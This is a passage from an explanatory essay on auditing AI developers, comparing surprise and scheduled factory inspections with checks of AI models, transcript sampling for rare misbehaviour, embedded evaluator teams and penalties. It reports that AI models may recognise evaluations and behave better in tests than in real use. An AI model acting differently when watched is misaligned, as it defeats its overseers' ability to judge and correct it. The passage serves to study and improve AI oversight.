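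Preparing files for the outside investigation had a useful side effect: the company discovered its own mistake. The mistake also shows that an auditor can't assume the first set of records is complete, even if nobody is hiding anything. The second scan used a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots. An outside team could test the scan by planting known examples of the behaviour among the transcripts.

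An auditor can also test a chatbot from anywhere through an ordinary account. Like the undercover shoppers in Chile, the auditor needs no appointment and looks like any other customer. Such a test is cheaper and harder to prepare for than any factory audit. However, an ordinary account gives access only to what the company sells, not to models that only staff use. Gomez and colleagues point out that current external assessments largely leave out the risks of such internal use. A customer also can't switch off a model's safeguards to see what it could do without them, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

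The model under review may not be the one people are using. METR's October and November reviews assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared 97 and 113 days after that date, about as long as the average gap between major releases. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. Factory certificates could work the same way, but factories rarely replace all their machinery as often as AI developers release major models.

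An AI model can learn to recognise an evaluation without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the official driving pattern. After the Mythos 5 incident, newer models behaved better in tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Changing the date of a test does not solve this problem, so the evaluator has to make the test resemble ordinary work or use logs to study what the model did in real use.

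A leak from an audit can do far more damage to an AI developer than to a factory. Leaking a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could give away the whole product, whereas leaking the layout of a sewing room does little harm. Details of a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals. Developers therefore have good reasons to restrict access, but they can also use those reasons as excuses. Gomez and colleagues describe compromises such as tiers of access, secure rooms and time limits. An auditor could accept these for the weights and still insist on seeing every test result.

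Finally, inspectors of AI developers struggle to make credible threats. A clothing brand can replace a factory that fails an audit, but a government that banned one of the few leading developers from its market would also hurt the businesses that depend on that developer's models, so it might prefer to overlook a violation. If a developer did believe the threat, it would have an enormous incentive to hide problems, as Plambeck and Taylor's model predicts. Regulators would probably do better with a fine that is large enough to deter violations but small enough that they would actually impose it, and they could keep bans for deliberate deception.

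### When to surprise a developer and when to make an appointment

As in factories, surprise inspections are most useful for checking things that can change quickly, such as whether the filter that blocks dangerous requests is running, whether anyone answers the monitoring system's alerts on a Sunday, and whether customers get the model the auditor tested. An auditor can check the filter and the model at random times through ordinary accounts, at almost no cost. The gain from surprise may be larger than the 10% estimated for nursing homes, because a company can change its software in minutes, but nobody has measured it.

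Random checks are much less useful for finding rare events. If a model misbehaves in one transcript in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one example, which is feasible with software. But if each of Anthropic's four incidents appeared in a single transcript, the auditor would have had to draw more than half of the 481 million transcripts for the same chance of including at least one. To find incidents that rare, an auditor has to search every transcript or follow up on a warning.

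Scheduled access is better for questions that take weeks of work, such as how a company trained a model or how its managers decided to release it. The company needs time to prepare secure rooms and make specialists available, and the evidence is hard to remove overnight. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests. Neither is easy to arrange for a surprise visit.

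The best time for a deep review is before a company starts to use a new model internally. A review just before public release comes late, when the company is under the most pressure to pass. The company could predict the date of the earlier review, but an auditor with access to the training records could check whether the company had trained the model on the test in the preceding months.

An embedded team can combine the two approaches. The developer knows the evaluators will be in the building every day, but it need not know which logs they will read, which team they will visit or which customer accounts they use. The evaluators could choose some of these at random each week and spend the rest of their time following up on suspicions. To keep the choices secret, they would need to store their plans on their own computers rather than the developer's. Their contract should also prevent the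 developer from ending their access early because of what they find.
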